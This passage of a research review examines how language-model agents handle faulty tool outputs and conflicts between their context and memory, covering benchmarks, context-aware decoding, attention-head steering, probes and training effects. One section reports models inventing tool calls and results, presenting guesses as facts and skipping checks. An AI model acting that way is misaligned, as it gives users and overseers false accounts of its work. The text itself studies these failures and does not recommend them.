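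Agents treated the tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of runs in which the tool call had worked properly, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms. Agents reacted to the three explicit errors at almost identical rates, although each error called for a different response. This suggests that agents mainly react to the presence of an error message.

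Asking two of the models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected made no difference. When values were wrong, they noticed a problem in 60.6% of runs without the request and 59.6% with it. A notice inside the tool's result works better. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a separate program attached notices to suspicious results, which raised the share of tasks that four models completed from 10.9% to 28.1%, even though the system prompt already told the agents to inspect unexpected outputs. After about half of the notices, the agent switched to a listed substitute tool, so the list may have helped as much as the warning.

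The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps agents handle faulty tool output. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning, wrong answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while correct answers stayed the same. Without reasoning, agents gave wrong answers in cases where they would otherwise have reported failure. Kraishan, by contrast, found that reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same family. The reasoning models changed their next action more often, but recovered no more often. The two results may be compatible, because Kraishan counted a fault as noticed only if the agent wrote about it, and reasoning models may comment less on tool output. The difference Kraishan found was also largest in one of the three model families, Qwen.

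### Correct answers after a false result

An agent may receive a false tool result, say nothing about it and still answer correctly. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* (ICML 2026) started from successful runs on HotpotQA's two-article questions. It replaced one tool output on which the answer depended, using six kinds of change, then let the agent continue with working tools.

Across 3,175 such runs with three models, agents reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs that the researchers judged. In 54.8% of the judged runs, they did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong, which the paper calls silent recovery. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases, depending on the condition, and Llama 3.3 70B in 71% to 78%. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or plainly irrelevant, but they usually didn't notice when it was fluent and false.

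Suppose a tool gives the wrong birthplace for a novelist. An agent that recovers silently might have found the right one in a later search, or it might have known the birthplace all along and never used the tool's answer. The second explanation is plausible for many of these runs, because HotpotQA is based on Wikipedia and the researchers kept only questions that the agent had already answered correctly. An agent that remembered the answers would look very robust in this test even if it ignored every tool result. Similarly, *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) notes that accuracy scores can hide the difference between a model that never calls a needed tool and one that calls it and ignores the result.

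Silent recovery does no harm if the user wants only the final answer, but the false result stays in the agent's history, and the agent may already have put it in a report or passed it to another program. Kraishan's results show that a measure of success can fail to detect the effects of a false result. After the agent received a wrong value, the simulated service ended in the expected state in 60.4% of runs, close to the 63.3% for two runs without any fault. A number that the agent only reads can change what it tells the user without changing anything in the service.

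### Giving up a correct answer

In that HotpotQA test, the tools gave one false output and then worked again. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with tools that kept returning false content. The tools were a web search, a second model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. The researchers first tested what each model could answer without tools. The table gives averages in percent for plausible errors.

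| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adopted the false content | Adopted it despite answering correctly without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Summaries by another model | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code execution | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

The code results are the clearest sign of excessive trust. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems by itself, but adopted the program's wrong number on 60.2% of those it could solve. The rate was much lower for Gemini 3.7 Flash (7.1%) and Muse Glimmer (4.7%), so this level of trust isn't inevitable.

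Agents' trust in search results is harder to judge. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading altered search results. The researchers chose one false answer per question and wrote it into the results, so an agent that searched again was likely to find the same answer. Believing several sources that agree is often sensible, especially about facts that change, but agents also adopted answers unrelated to the question in 12.6% of cases. Accepting such an answer, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor, is less sensible. Stronger models also adopted plausible false answers. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each did so about half the time on a smaller set of questions.

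Six of the models also received the same false material in other ways. They adopted wrong numbers in 40.2% of cases when the numbers came from the code tool, 1.8% when the user supplied them, and 3.8% when they appeared as background text. The gap is very large, although the set-ups also differed in other respects, such as whether the model could call tools. Results from single-document tests may therefore be a poor guide to how far the same model trusts a program it has just run. For search results and summaries, it made little difference whether the material came from a tool or from the user.

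Some agents noticed a problem with a wrong number but still adopted it. Two Qwen reasoning models had mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the code runs that ended with the false answer, and had written down the correct value in 73% and 64% of them. Better error detection would not have helped in these cases. Across all models, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false search or code results included a warning to the user. Prompting six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered adoption of false results from 40.2% to 30.4% for code and from 75.4% to 70.0% for search, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools were right.

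Agents that interpret images seem to give up correct answers less often. In 309 sampled cases in *ToolGate* (2026), a model had the right answer before it received a wrong tool output. It switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). The image stays in the context, which may help because the model can check the tool's output against it.

#### Tool and memory by subject

Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, had seven models answer questions once from memory alone and once with tools alone. The two answers disagreed most often in mathematics and science and least often in the humanities and social sciences. By model, the rate of disagreement ranged from 14.1% for GPT-4o to 83.2% for a small Llama model. (The paper gives an average of 49.8%, but its seven rates average 39.9%.)

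The researchers then asked each model to settle the conflict. They report that GPT-4o chose the tool's answer and the one from memory about equally often, Llama 3.3 70B chose the tool's slightly more often, and the three weakest models almost never chose the tool's. These figures don't establish which source the models prefer, because they can't be the rates that the paper defines. The paper defines the rate of choosing each source only over questions on which the two answers disagreed, yet for six of the seven models the two rates add up exactly to the share of questions on which the answers agreed.

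The study is more informative about which source was correct. When GPT-4o's tool-based answer disagreed with its answer from memory, the tool-based answer was right in about 51% of cases, the answer from memory in 19% and neither in 30%. For QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the tool-based answer was right in only 7% of cases and the answer from memory in 44%. QwQ probably used its tools badly. A calculator gives a wrong answer if the model enters the wrong expression, so a model that often makes mistakes in its tool calls has good reason to prefer its own answer.

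### Following a tool that is usually better

In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B a tool, a graph neural network trained to predict a research paper's subject with the help of its citation links. The agent's answer matched the tool's in 97.6% to 99.2% of cases. The tool could also return a score meant to flag predictions that were likely to be wrong, but in 83% of cases the agent called the tool once, for the prediction, and never requested the score. Agreement with the tool rose with model size, from 60% at 1.5 billion parameters to 98% at seven billion.

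The agent plainly didn't weigh the tool's prediction, but following it was a good policy on average because the tool was right more often than the model alone. Their accuracies were 71% and 42% on papers linked mostly to others on the same subject, and 30% and 16% on papers linked mostly to other subjects. Wang and Vemuri measure how much accuracy the agent loses by deferring to the tool, comparing it with an ideal selector that picks the right answer whenever any of their methods finds it. This selector would reach 93% in the first group, but no real agent could match it without already knowing the answers. They estimate that a selector using signals such as the tool's confidence would raise overall accuracy from 48.1% to at most 53.7%.

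They also argue that the agent neglected a better alternative, a lookup of the linked papers' subjects that was right 81% of the time in the first group. But in their experiment a separate agent had that lookup, so the agent with the neural network could not have used it.

### Results that the tool never returned

An agent can also misreport a tool, by stating the result it expected when the tool returned something else or never ran. The tool may then have worked perfectly, or reported its failure clearly, and the user still gets a false account. Anthropic gave the problem its own section, "Misrepresenting tool results", in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. (A system card is the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a new model.)

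*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes tests in which the model lacked a tool that the request required. Earlier Claude models often wrote out a tool call and a made-up result, as if they had really used a command line or database. Opus 4.5 avoided inventing things in 35.1% of these tests and Opus 4.6 in 26.0%. Mythos Preview avoided it in 84.8%, typically by stating that it lacked the tool and offering an alternative.

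That improvement concerns a missing tool, which is an easy failure to notice. Problems in everyday use are less obvious. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Mythos 5 draws on 886 real sessions inside the company. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. An agent that skips such a check may report success without knowing whether the tool's output supports it.

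Training agents not to trust instructions that someone has hidden in the text they read, an attack called prompt injection, may also affect their honesty. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi reads that model's system card as showing better honesty, especially in agent work, but weaker resistance to prompt injection. The blogger suggests that Anthropic probably removed some training against injections because it encouraged dishonesty.

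## Changing reliance on context without retraining

A developer can prompt a model to trust a document or ignore it, but the models in Jeripity Venkata's test differed widely in how well they followed an instruction to use their own knowledge. Anyone with access to a model's internal calculations can also adjust the scores from which it picks its next word, or change the numbers inside the network while it runs. Neither method changes the trained weights, so a developer can turn the adjustment on for one question and off for the next.

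### Context-aware decoding

At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and decoding is the process of picking tokens from them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed computing the scores twice, once with the document and once without it, and favouring the tokens that the document makes more likely. They call this context-aware decoding. If $c$ is the document, $x$ the question and $y_{<t}$ the answer so far, the probabilities for the next token $y_t$ are

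$$\mathrm{softmax}\big[(1+a)\,\mathrm{logit}(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}) - a\,\mathrm{logit}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

The number $a$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and $a = 0$ gives ordinary decoding.

In one of the paper's examples, a document states that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many times Argentina has won, Meta's LLaMA model still answers "Two", partly because its training data are out of date. The invented scores below show how the method could correct this with $a = 1$.

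| | "Three" (document) | "Two" (memory) |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the document | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Score without the document | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Combined score | 2 × 2.0 − 0.0 = 4.0 | 2 × 2.5 − 3.0 = 2.0 |

Under ordinary decoding, "Two" leads by 0.5. The document had already moved the gap between the answers by 2.5 points towards "Three", and the formula adds this shift a second time, so "Three" leads by 2.0. If these were the only two possible answers, the probability of "Three" would rise from 38% to 88%. In general, the lead of "Three" is $-0.5 + 2.5a$, so any $a$ above 0.2 changes the answer to "Three".

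Shi and colleagues tested the method on Natural Questions, with both the original documents and versions altered by Longpre and colleagues' name swap. With $a = 1$, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA gave the swapped name in 37.7% of cases, up from 9.6%, and its accuracy on the original documents rose from 23.8% to 34.0%. With $a = 0.5$, its summaries of news articles also scored higher on an automatic measure of factual consistency. Google's FLAN-T5, whose training had included instruction following and Natural Questions, gained much less. Its 11-billion-parameter version fell from 85.5% to 82.5% accuracy on the original documents.

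The method requires the model to process the text twice, which *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) puts at double the computation of ordinary decoding. Like ClashEval's correction, it also requires access to the token scores.

The large gain on swapped names means that the model repeats false statements more often. The formula doesn't account for whether the document is true. If Argentina had won only twice and the document were a forgery, the same scores would still have switched the answer to "Three".

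### Misleading and redundant passages

In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) measured the harm from passages that should not have changed the model's answer. They attached three kinds of passage to questions from Natural Questions. Some restated the right answer, some contained a tempting wrong detail such as a nearby year, and some gave the right answer to questions the model had got wrong. The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. AdaCAD, CoCoA and NWCAD are later variants of the method.

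| Decoding method | Passage restates the answer | Misleading passage | Passage corrects the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 58.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| Ordinary decoding with the passage | 77.6 | 36.2 | 51.9 |
| Context-aware decoding | 60.4 | 11.4 | 53.1 |
| AdaCAD | 80.0 | 31.4 | 55.4 |
| CoCoA | 72.8 | 64.6 | 59.9 |
| NWCAD | 84.4 | 66.0 | 64.1 |

The misleading passages cut accuracy from 60.4% to 36.2% under ordinary decoding and to 11.4% under context-aware decoding. Context-aware decoding gained only about one point on the passages that corrected the model. In one example, the model had learned that the United States normalised relations with China on January 1, 1979, but it answered "1978" when given a passage that mentioned a major announcement that year.

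Context-aware decoding can make a model answer wrongly even when its memory and the passage agree. When asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, Llama correctly named Michael Gambon both with and without the passage. With context-aware decoding, it named Richard Harris, the actor who had died. The formula subtracts the most from the answer the model would most likely give from memory, here Gambon. The passage also mentioned the first actor's death, which may have raised Harris's score enough for the formula to put him ahead.

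The later variants adjust $a$ at each token. AdaCAD makes it larger when the probabilities with and without the document differ more, so a passage that changes little gets little extra weight. CoCoA also accounts for the model's confidence. These changes reduce the damage from redundant passages, but a large difference in probabilities shows only that the document disagrees with the model's memory, and a convincing falsehood can produce that difference as easily as a correction can. On misleading passages, AdaCAD scored below ordinary decoding for all three models that Tao and Agrawal tested.

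Their own method, NWCAD, usually chooses one of the two sets of scores, and it blended them for only 1% to 2% of tokens. For each token, it uses the scores from memory if the passage barely changes the probabilities and the model is confident without it. Otherwise it normally uses the scores computed with the passage. This should protect the model from passages that add nothing, but a persuasive false passage changes the probabilities a lot, so NWCAD uses it. With swapped names, NWCAD gave the false answer 54.6% of the time, compared with 50.6% for ordinary decoding.

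NWCAD's score on misleading passages is also uncertain. The paper reports 66.0% for Llama 3.1 8B in its main results and 31% in a test on 100 questions of the same kind, a difference too large to be due to chance.

The original context-aware decoding method may not help newer models, even when the aim is to follow the document. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) tested it on ConFiQA, a set of questions with counterfactual passages. On the simplest questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave the passage's answer 49.0% of the time with ordinary decoding and 38.1% with context-aware decoding. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.2% to 62.0%. AdaCAD helped Qwen but not Llama on these questions.

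### Attention heads that favour memory or context

Decoding methods work only on the model's final scores, while steering changes the calculation that produces them. A language model consists of layers, and for each token it keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, to which every layer adds something. Within each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. The vector after the last layer determines the scores for the next token.

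Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for attention heads that favour either the model's memory or its context. They used the false-capital prompts that Fouilhé and colleagues later repeated. For a prompt that gave London as Poland's capital, they calculated how much each of the 384 heads in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model raised the score of "Warsaw" relative to "London". They called heads that favoured the remembered city memory heads, and those that favoured the stated one in-context heads.

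Multiplying the output of a single memory head by −0.7 raised the share of answers naming the city stated in the context from 26% to 86%, and cut the share naming the remembered city from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the same head raised the share of remembered answers only to 50%. The effect didn't carry over to other kinds of facts, where the same change mostly produced more invalid answers. The head strongly promoted geographical words, so it probably helps the model recall places rather than controlling its use of memory in general.

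Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, switched off groups of attention heads in eight models with up to 13 billion parameters. On questions about capitals, this could raise the average share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, or the share based on the context from 50.3% to 88.8%.

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) found that a developer can't label each head once and then use the labels for any question, although the results above suggest otherwise. The paper identified the four heads in the small model Gemma 2B whose removal most increased the probability of the context's answer when the context was one false sentence. When the context was a fluent false paragraph, removing two of the four decreased that probability instead. For one of these heads, removal changed the probability by +0.13 with the sentence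 and by −0.17 with the paragraph.

Changes to several heads can also interfere with one another. With the false paragraphs, removing the best single head raised the probability of the target answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24. Removing the best ten raised it to only 0.14, although removing any one of the ten alone helped. Li and colleagues attribute this to changes in early layers, which alter the input to later heads and therefore what those heads do.

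JuICE (Just Run Twice) selects attention heads whose effect is consistent across several kinds of conflict between the context and the model's memory. It runs the model once to record what these heads produce, then runs it again and adds scaled copies of the recorded outputs. When JuICE was set to favour memory and the context was a fluent false paragraph, the share of questions Gemma answered correctly from memory rose from 0.2% to 73.4%, averaged over six kinds of fact. When set to favour the context, JuICE raised Gemma's average score on five tests from 45.0% to 66.2%, compared with 51.1% for context-aware decoding.

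### A single direction that works as a control

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for the part of a model that determines whether it answers from its context or from what it learned in training. They needed a model that could do either on request, so they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 2,048 examples that paired a false passage with an instruction to ignore the context or to use only the context. They could then compare two runs that differed only in the instruction.

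The researchers copied the attention outputs at the last token of the prompt from one run into the other. Copying those from layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer from one source to the other. The context's answer became likely only after layer 24. The middle layers therefore seem to encode which source to use, and later layers retrieve the answer from it.

The next step was to find what in those layers carried the choice. The vector after layer 16 has thousands of numbers, and Minder and colleagues looked for a single direction in it. They swapped only the part of the vector that lay along a candidate direction between the paired runs, and adjusted the direction until the swap reliably changed the answer. All the model's weights stayed fixed during this search. If $h$ is the vector and $u$ is the direction (a vector of length 1), they can then steer the model with

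$$\tilde{h} = h - (u^\top h)\,u + k\,u$$

This replaces the amount of $u$ in the vector with a fixed amount $k$. The value of $k$ is 6 to get answers from the context and −6 to get answers from memory.

To test the control, they deleted the instruction from the prompt and set $k$ by hand. They counted a question as correct only if the model gave the context's answer when $k$ was 6 and the remembered answer when $k$ was −6. With this change along only one direction in one layer, the trained model got 83% right, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction.

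The same direction also worked in the ordinary chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had never seen the training examples. With the direction, the model scored 73%, far better than with written instructions. The base version, which isn't trained to follow instructions, scored zero with the direction unless the prompt contained examples. With ten examples, the direction worked better than written instructions. The direction worked poorly in a base version that had gone through the same extra training. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, and each direction transferred between versions of its own model. They searched for a new direction in each model family, so their results don't show that one family's direction works in another.

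Models that followed the written instructions better also showed a larger gap between the two instructions along this direction (correlation 0.91). Steering may therefore have much the same effect as a clear instruction, but act more directly, which would explain why it can help models that handle the written instruction badly.

The control worked best when the model could copy its answer from the context. For example, if the question is (5+1)/2 and the context gives the result as 7, the model only has to repeat the 7. The model was less reliable when it had to calculate with a claim from the context, such as that 5+1 equals 8. Many practical uses of a document, including writing a program for a changed library, also require the model to apply information rather than copy it.

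### Conflicts in program code

In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of use with Llama 3 models of one, three and eight billion parameters. They asked a model to solve a Python exercise and recorded which functions and operators its solution used. They then repeated the exercise with a made-up notice that Python had removed one of those functions, replaced one with a new function that behaved the same way, or removed one of those operators.

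The models usually ignored the notice. The largest one still used the supposedly removed function in 83% of cases and the supposedly removed operator in 89%. When the notice named a replacement, the model used only the new function in 26% of cases and both functions in 14%. Since the notices were false, most of the programs that ignored them would have run correctly in real Python. Ignoring a true notice, as in the SciPy example at the start, produces code that doesn't run.

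#### Detecting a conflict

The researchers trained probes to detect from the model's internal state whether it was relying on its memory or on the conflicting context. A probe is a simple classifier, and here its input was the network's internal vector at the first token of the answer. When trained and tested on the same kind of task, the probes for the largest model reached over 99% accuracy on factual questions and 100% on code.

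The probes did much worse when trained on factual questions and tested on code, with accuracy close to 50%, the level of guessing, at most layers. The paper's headline figure of 80.65% comes from the best of the 32 layers in the largest model. The neighbouring layers scored 63% and 73%, so the result isn't a fluke of one layer, but picking the best layer after seeing the test results overstates the accuracy to expect on new data. The perfect score on code may also be misleading. Half of the code prompts contained a conflicting statement and half a true one, so a probe might have learned to recognise the wording of the notices.

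*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* trained a similar probe on pairs of facts, one matching the model's memory and one contradicting it. The matching and contradicting facts formed separate clusters in the model's internal representations, but irrelevant text made the clusters harder to separate. The system therefore splits a document into single statements and discards the irrelevant ones before applying the probe.

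#### Steering the code

Bae and colleagues built a steering vector from the average difference between the model's activations on conflicting and ordinary prompts. They kept only the part that lay along the probe's direction, then added or subtracted it while the model wrote. They measured success as the share of answers that switched to the intended source, excluding those that already used it before steering.

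For the largest model, the vector switched 20% to 26% of answers towards memory on two sets of exercises, but only 6% to 11% towards the notice. A programmer with new documentation needs the second kind of switch. A vector built from factual questions had an overall success rate of 12.6% on code. (The abstract describes 12.6% as an improvement over a random baseline, but the results table gives it as the plain success rate.)

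These rates are far below Minder and colleagues' 83%, but the studies differ in how they chose a direction as well as in their tasks. Minder and colleagues searched for a direction that changed the answer, while Bae and colleagues used one that distinguished two kinds of prompt. A direction that is good for detecting a conflict can have little influence on how the model resolves it.

### Which source is right

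Someone still has to decide whether to push the model toward its memory or its context. Li and colleagues treat the model's memory as correct in one set of tests and the context as correct in the other, and they set JuICE accordingly. Minder and colleagues leave it to future work to have a model decide for itself when to use its context. A conflict probe doesn't show which source is right, because an outdated memory and a false document both produce a conflict. At most, a probe could prompt a further step, such as another search or a warning to the user.

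These methods are also largely untested in agents that take many steps. All the experiments above used single prompts, most with a short passage and a short answer. Two papers apply steering to agents, but neither tests whether it makes an agent rely more or less on what a tool returned. *Neural Procedural Memory* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) turns an agent's past experience into steering vectors that help it carry out tasks. *RealControlBench* (2026) tests steering in 600 multi-turn conversations where the agent must call a tool, ask for missing information or decline because it lacks the right tool.

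These methods are harder to apply to an agent than to a single question. Context-aware decoding compares the model's scores with and without the context, so the developer has to choose which text to leave out. An agent's context includes the user's request, tool outputs and the agent's own earlier statements. If the developer removes all of it, the model no longer has the task description. If the developer removes only the tool outputs, the method would increase the influence of accurate and faulty outputs alike, including the half-complete revenue table that one agent added up. Increasing reliance on the whole context might also give more weight to an agent's own earlier mistakes, such as those that misled Nemotron.

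Some agents' failures may not involve a conflict between context and memory. An agent that passes over `solution.sh` has no remembered answer for steering to suppress. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) addresses the more general problem of models not using decisive evidence in their context, such as a single line in a tool's output, but it does so by training the model further.

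## Training that lowers or raises reliance on context

Unlike decoding and steering, further training changes a model's weights, and it can shift the model's reliance on context even when nobody intends it to. After a model has learned to continue general text, developers usually train it on requests paired with good replies, a stage called instruction tuning. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that instruction tuning increases the model's use of documents only at first, even though many of the training requests come with a document.

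### A rise and then a fall

Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned three open models of about seven billion parameters on common instruction datasets. They tested at intervals during training whether each model followed text that contradicted its memory. The tests used biographies of 500 real people with altered details, passages about made-up world events, and instructions that conflict with a famous quotation. For example, the model has to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of "fonder".

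When Goyal and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the TULU dataset, its rate of following the context rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%. Meanwhile, its average score on four standard benchmarks kept rising, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the fall. The researchers call this pattern context-parametric inversion. It appeared with all three models and all three datasets they tested, and telling the model to put the context first didn't prevent it.

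The altered biographies are false, so a model that follows them less could be better for a user who wants the truth. The quotation test is better evidence of a loss, because the user has plainly asked for the unusual ending. Llama 2's score on that test rose from 40% to 70% before declining.

Memorising more facts that competed with the test passages does not seem to fully explain the drop in reliance on context. When Goyal and colleagues removed the 5% of examples in another dataset, Alpaca, that mentioned countries or capitals, training on the rest still lowered reliance on context in questions about capitals. Reliance also fell when they kept only the roughly 30% of Alpaca examples that came with a context, and even when they trained on SQuAD, a reading test in which every passage contains the answer word for word.

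The effect of a training example depended on whether the model needed the context to answer it. For example, the model has to read a passage about Emmy's love of playing the violin to answer which instrument she played, but it can answer the same question about Einstein from memory. Goyal and colleagues measured how well the model could predict each reference answer without the context, then removed the quarter of examples whose answers it predicted best. When the model was trained on the rest, its reliance on context barely fell with Alpaca and did not fall with SQuAD. However, training on the smaller Alpaca set also led to lower scores on standard benchmarks.

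#### Why known answers teach a model not to read

Training changes the weights most where the model's error is largest. If the model gives the right answer a probability $p$, the usual loss is $-\log p$, and the upward push on that answer's score is proportional to $1-p$. The invented numbers below show how the model's reliance on context can change.

| | Emmy (answer only in the passage) | Einstein (answer already known) |
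|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer at the start | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Push at the start | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Probability later in training | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Push later in training | 0.02 | 0.15 |

Early in training, examples like Emmy's influence the model most, and it learns to attend to the passage. Once it gets nearly all of these right, most of the remaining training signal comes from examples like Einstein's. The model can improve on those by attending more to the name "Einstein", which it already associates with the violin. Total attention is fixed, so this leaves less for the passage.

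Goyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a network with one layer. If $p_c$ is the probability of the context's answer and $p_a$ that of the remembered one, they track

$$M = \frac{p_c}{p_c + p_a}$$

and show that $M$ is higher after one training step than either before it or after two. The proof assumes a suitable step size and at least as many examples that need the context as examples that don't. It shows that the mechanism is possible, but doesn't establish that large models work this way. In Llama 2, average attention to the context did rise and then fall, though Goyal and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from this.

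Their analysis also implies that repeating a good example can make it less useful for teaching the model to rely on context. Each time the model trains on Emmy's passage, it stores a little of the answer in its weights, so after enough repetitions it may be able to answer without the passage.

The account resembles that of Engländer and colleagues, who suspect that agents learn to disregard surprises from example runs in which nearly every tool output fits the plan. However, their attempts to train agents to heed surprises failed.

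### Chat markers and attention to the user's text

Instruction tuning can also make models worse at finding information in their context, even when it doesn't conflict with what they memorized. In *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park inside unrelated text and asked models to retrieve it. Most of the eight open models they tested made more errors after tuning than before.

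The ability remained, since errors fell again when Wang and colleagues removed the markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's reply. Llama 2 13B reproduced 92.1% of the sentence's key words with the markers and 95.8% without them. The markers also shifted attention from the user's text to the model's own reply. Manually shifting it back raised the figure from 92.1% to 93.8%, but slightly lowered the score on questions that required calculation with facts from a passage.

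Like Goyal and colleagues, they attribute the problem to training examples that don't need the context. They scored each example by how much a tuned model attended to the user's text while producing the reply. By this measure, only 10% to 23% of the instructions in three popular datasets depended on the context, though the share depends on a threshold the researchers chose.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues added a special token to those instructions during training, so that users could later add it when they wanted the model to rely on their text. This improved SQuAD scores in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.2 to 2.9 points, but ratings of general helpfulness fell in three of the nine. The token doesn't indicate whether the text is true. They didn't test false passages, but a model that attends more to its context would probably repeat more of the errors in it.

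### Base and tuned models in 2026

Newer comparisons mostly agree that tuned models follow contradictory context less than their base models do. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) tested three pairs of small base and tuned models on false claims, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. The base models followed a single false sentence in 65% to 87% of cases, and the tuned models in 22% to 37%. Tuning made little difference when a fluent passage made the same claim; the base models followed it in at least 98% of cases, and the tuned models in 88% to 99%.

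Mostly the same attention heads mattered before and after tuning, but their strengths changed. Pandere and colleagues infer that steering tools built for a base model should also work on its tuned version, though they didn't test this.

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) likewise found that most tuned models followed context less, though Qwen3-8B was an exception. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), tuning reduced the harm that context did to answers by 40% to 70% on one dataset.

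These results are hard to reconcile with those of Jeripity Venkata, where four of five recent assistants followed a single false sentence at least 94% of the time, even on the facts they were most certain about. Those assistants are much larger and were tested with different questions and prompts, so it is unclear which difference explains the gap. Comparisons of finished models also can't show whether reliance on context rose and then fell during training, because they cover only its start and end.

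### Training with documents that always help

Other training data make the model rely more on its context. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) argue that a model trained with informative documents learns to look up answers in the context instead of storing them in its weights. It then does better with a good document, but worse when the document is missing or misleading.

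The researchers trained five Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Every question came with eight "documents", each a single sentence written by a Gemini model. $k$ of them supported the right answer, and the other $8-k$ came from a different subject, such as health sentences beside a law question. Setting $k$ to 0, 4 or 8 changed how much of the text was useful while keeping the number of sentences the same.

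They then tested each model on new questions with no documents, with eight supporting sentences, and with eight sentences that pointed to a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four subjects, after training with $k$ = 0, 4 and 8.

| Model size | No documents | Supporting documents | Misleading documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 28.6 / 26.1 / 23.2 | 47.7 / 72.9 / 73.8 | 25.6 / 11.0 / 8.9 |
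| 1.7 billion | 40.6 / 39.3 / 37.0 | 68.5 / 81.2 / 79.6 | 32.2 / 22.6 / 17.7 |
| 4 billion | 54.4 / 51.4 / 49.1 | 81.2 / 87.6 / 87.8 | 39.0 / 22.2 / 22.3 |
| 8 billion | 57.6 / 56.4 / 55.9 | 84.1 / 88.7 / 89.7 | 41.5 / 23.6 / 23.5 |
| 14 billion | 64.7 / 62.3 / 58.4 | 86.3 / 89.8 / 89.8 | 43.0 / 30.2 / 28.5 |

Training the largest model with eight relevant sentences instead of none raised its score by 3.5 points when the documents were good. It lowered the score by 6.3 points when there were no documents and by 14.5 points when the documents were misleading. Training with four relevant sentences was enough to cause most of the drop with misleading documents.

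Training with irrelevant sentences had the opposite effect. With misleading documents, the largest model got 36.9% right before any of this training and 43.0% after training with $k=0$. The smallest model also became more resistant to misleading documents, but it learned to disregard useful ones too, and its accuracy with good documents fell from 60.7% to 47.7%.

The experiment does not show that plentiful information is the cause, because every relevant sentence in training also supported the right answer, so trusting them was correct. Separating the effect of the amount of information from that of its reliability would require training a model on relevant sentences that sometimes mislead.

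#### Where the learning goes

Uzunoglu and colleagues also looked at which parts of the network changed, comparing attention heads with feed-forward layers, which seem to hold much of a language model's factual knowledge. Training on questions with eight relevant sentences pushed the attention heads to change more, relative to the feed-forward layers, than training on the questions alone.

Researchers retrained the three smallest models, updating only the attention weights or only the feed-forward weights. Compared with feed-forward training, attention-only training gave accuracy 2 to 9 points higher with supporting documents and 6 to 12 points lower with misleading ones. This is good evidence that which part of a model is trained affects how much it relies on context.

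They also offer a short proof that a longer context can reduce what the weights need to store. Let $\mathcal{I}_k(\rho)$ be the least information about a task that the weights must hold to keep the average error at or below $\rho$ with a context of size $k$ (here a length, not a number of relevant sentences). Then

$$\mathcal{I}_m(\rho) \le \mathcal{I}_k(\rho) \quad \text{for } k < m$$

because a model with the longer context could ignore the extra text and do whatever the other model did. The proof establishes only that the weights could hold less, which doesn't mean that training will find such a solution. In toy tasks, models came to depend on worked examples for manipulating bits and letters, but not for arithmetic on single digits.

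The paper's broader claim, that training on long texts weakens a model's knowledge, has less support. When the researchers trained small models from scratch on books, accuracy on question sets given without documents peaked at a context window of about 2,048 tokens and fell at longer windows. But the best window was longer for tests with longer items, so some of the decline may come from a mismatch between long training texts and short tests.

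### How both findings can hold

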